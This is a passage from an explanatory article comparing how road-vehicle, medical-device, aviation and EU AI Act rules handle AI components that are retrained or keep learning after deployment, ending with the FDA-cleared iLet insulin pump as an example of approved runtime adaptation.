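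A technical report contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, is meant to set requirements for functional safety and AI, but developers would have to follow it only if an authority or a customer insisted.

### Road vehicles: check each update

In December 2024, ISO published PAS 8800 on safety and AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of an AI component, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring on the road. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard, and it doesn't bind manufacturers by itself.

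The binding rules come from type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before manufacturers sell it. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must have a system for managing software updates. The manufacturer must track which software each approval covers and, before releasing an update, check whether it affects the approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

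The regulation suits a shuttle operator that reissues a policy once a year. The manufacturer can compare versions 1 and 2, repeat the braking tests on dry asphalt as well as wet leaves, and show the authority the results. It suits runtime learning poorly because it is written for a manufacturer that prepares an update and knows what is in it before sending it to the vehicles. If the shuttle changes its own weights after the last trip of the day, the manufacturer hasn't prepared the update and can't examine it until the shuttle has made it.

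### Medical devices: approve the plan

American medical device law goes furthest in letting a regulator approve changes in advance. Since December 2022, it has explicitly allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission. In December 2024, the FDA finalised non-binding guidance on such plans for AI devices.

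A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests and pass marks, and how the update will reach users. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they interact.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain the sepsis policy from Jia and colleagues' study every three months on records from new hospitals. The plan might keep the same inputs and drugs, and allow a new version only if it changes the vasopressor dose suddenly for no more than 3% of test patients, roughly the doctors' rate. The retrained policy in the study still made sudden changes for 8%, so the manufacturer could not release it. A version that recommended an additional drug would fall outside the plan and need its own submission.

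The plan also requires the manufacturer to replace a phrase like "close to clinician practice" with a number. This may be its greatest practical advantage, because the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on what would count as a bad update before there is a finished update to defend.

The guidance allows a plan to include automatic changes, and changes that differ from one hospital or patient to another, so a device could in principle adapt in service with the FDA's authorisation. But the changes have to be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate, so the manufacturer can't submit a plan stating only that the policy will keep learning from experience.

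Frequency matters as well. Suppose that one candidate update in ten is unsafe, and that the tests in the plan wrongly pass 1% of the unsafe ones. Then one update in 1,000 puts an unsafe policy into use:

| Updates | Unsafe policy released, on average |
|---|---|
| four a year | once every 250 years |
| one a night | once every 2.7 years |

Tests that are easily good enough for quarterly updates may be inadequate for nightly ones. An authority that approves a plan should therefore limit how often the manufacturer may release updates under it, or demand better tests as updates become more frequent.

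### The EU AI Act expects some systems to keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It doesn't prohibit high-risk systems from learning in service, and two of its provisions cover those that do.

If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The shuttle that learned to brake later at the school entrance had a problem of this kind, but it is less clear whether a lawyer would call its braking "biased". The wording seems to suit a system that ranks job applicants better than one that drives.

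Article 43 normally requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. This is close to the American plan, but the Act gives less detail on what the description must contain. A provider can't list the weights a learner will arrive at, but it could promise limits on performance, such as a minimum stopping margin. It is uncertain how precise those limits would have to be.

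Neither article applies directly to aircraft or most road vehicles, which have their own safety laws. But the EU must take some of the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for these sectors. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to those requirements, which are in Chapter III, Section 2. That section includes Article 15, so aviation has to consider the Act's warning about feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The exemption for changes planned in advance doesn't carry over to aviation, because it is in Article 43, outside that section.

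The Act does apply directly to AI safety components in, for example, the supply of water, gas and electricity. If a utility's pressure controller kept learning within limits its provider had described beforehand, the provider might comply without a new assessment for each change. But providers in this area carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so compliance would not mean that an independent assessor had approved the learning.

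These obligations do not apply yet. The EU Council gave final approval to a package of amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Some new rules took effect this month, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026). The December 2026 change listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page is unrelated to controllers. It bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material.

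### How close does any regime come to open-ended learning?

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, calls the existing frameworks fragmented and exploratory. The differences are easiest to see side by side:

| Regime | Frozen policy | Reissued policy | Runtime learning | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | covered, unless trained by reinforcement learning | controlled and documented change | forbidden | draft |
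| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | supervised learning only, up to level C | possible, with offline training | excluded | draft |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | no specific route; the assessor judges | impact analysis and repeated verification | no specific route | voluntary standard |
| Road vehicle type approval | approved as part of the vehicle | manufacturer checks whether the approval is affected | no specific route | binding |
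| FDA change control plans | reviewed with the device | no new submission if the plan covers it | only specific changes covered by the plan | binding law, non-binding guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | assessed before sale | new assessment if the change is substantial | allowed; changes planned in advance need no new assessment | law in force, main duties from December 2027 |

The AI Act's text is the most permissive, but nobody has yet had to show that a learning controller complies with it. The FDA has more experience and has already accepted adaptation in a role where mistakes can be fatal.

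In May 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the iLet, an insulin pump made by Beta Bionics. The pump's algorithm starts from the user's body weight and then keeps adjusting its doses to that person's blood sugar. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so this runtime adaptation is safety-critical. In the main trial, 219 people used the pump for 13 weeks. Each pump adapted to its own user, so the trial tested the rule for adapting on a sample of people rather than one final set of doses.

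That is a promising way to assess a learner, but the iLet's designers fixed the rule in advance, and it adjusts doses for a single well-understood task. A shuttle that can rewrite a whole network has far more ways to go wrong. The trial also covered only about 480,000 hours of use, far fewer than the 3 million failure-free hours the shuttle would need. It could still be informative because severe low blood sugar is common enough to count and occurred both in people using the pump and in those who kept their usual treatment, so the FDA could compare the two groups. Fatal collisions are much rarer, so the shuttle's assessor would learn very little about them from a trial of the same size.
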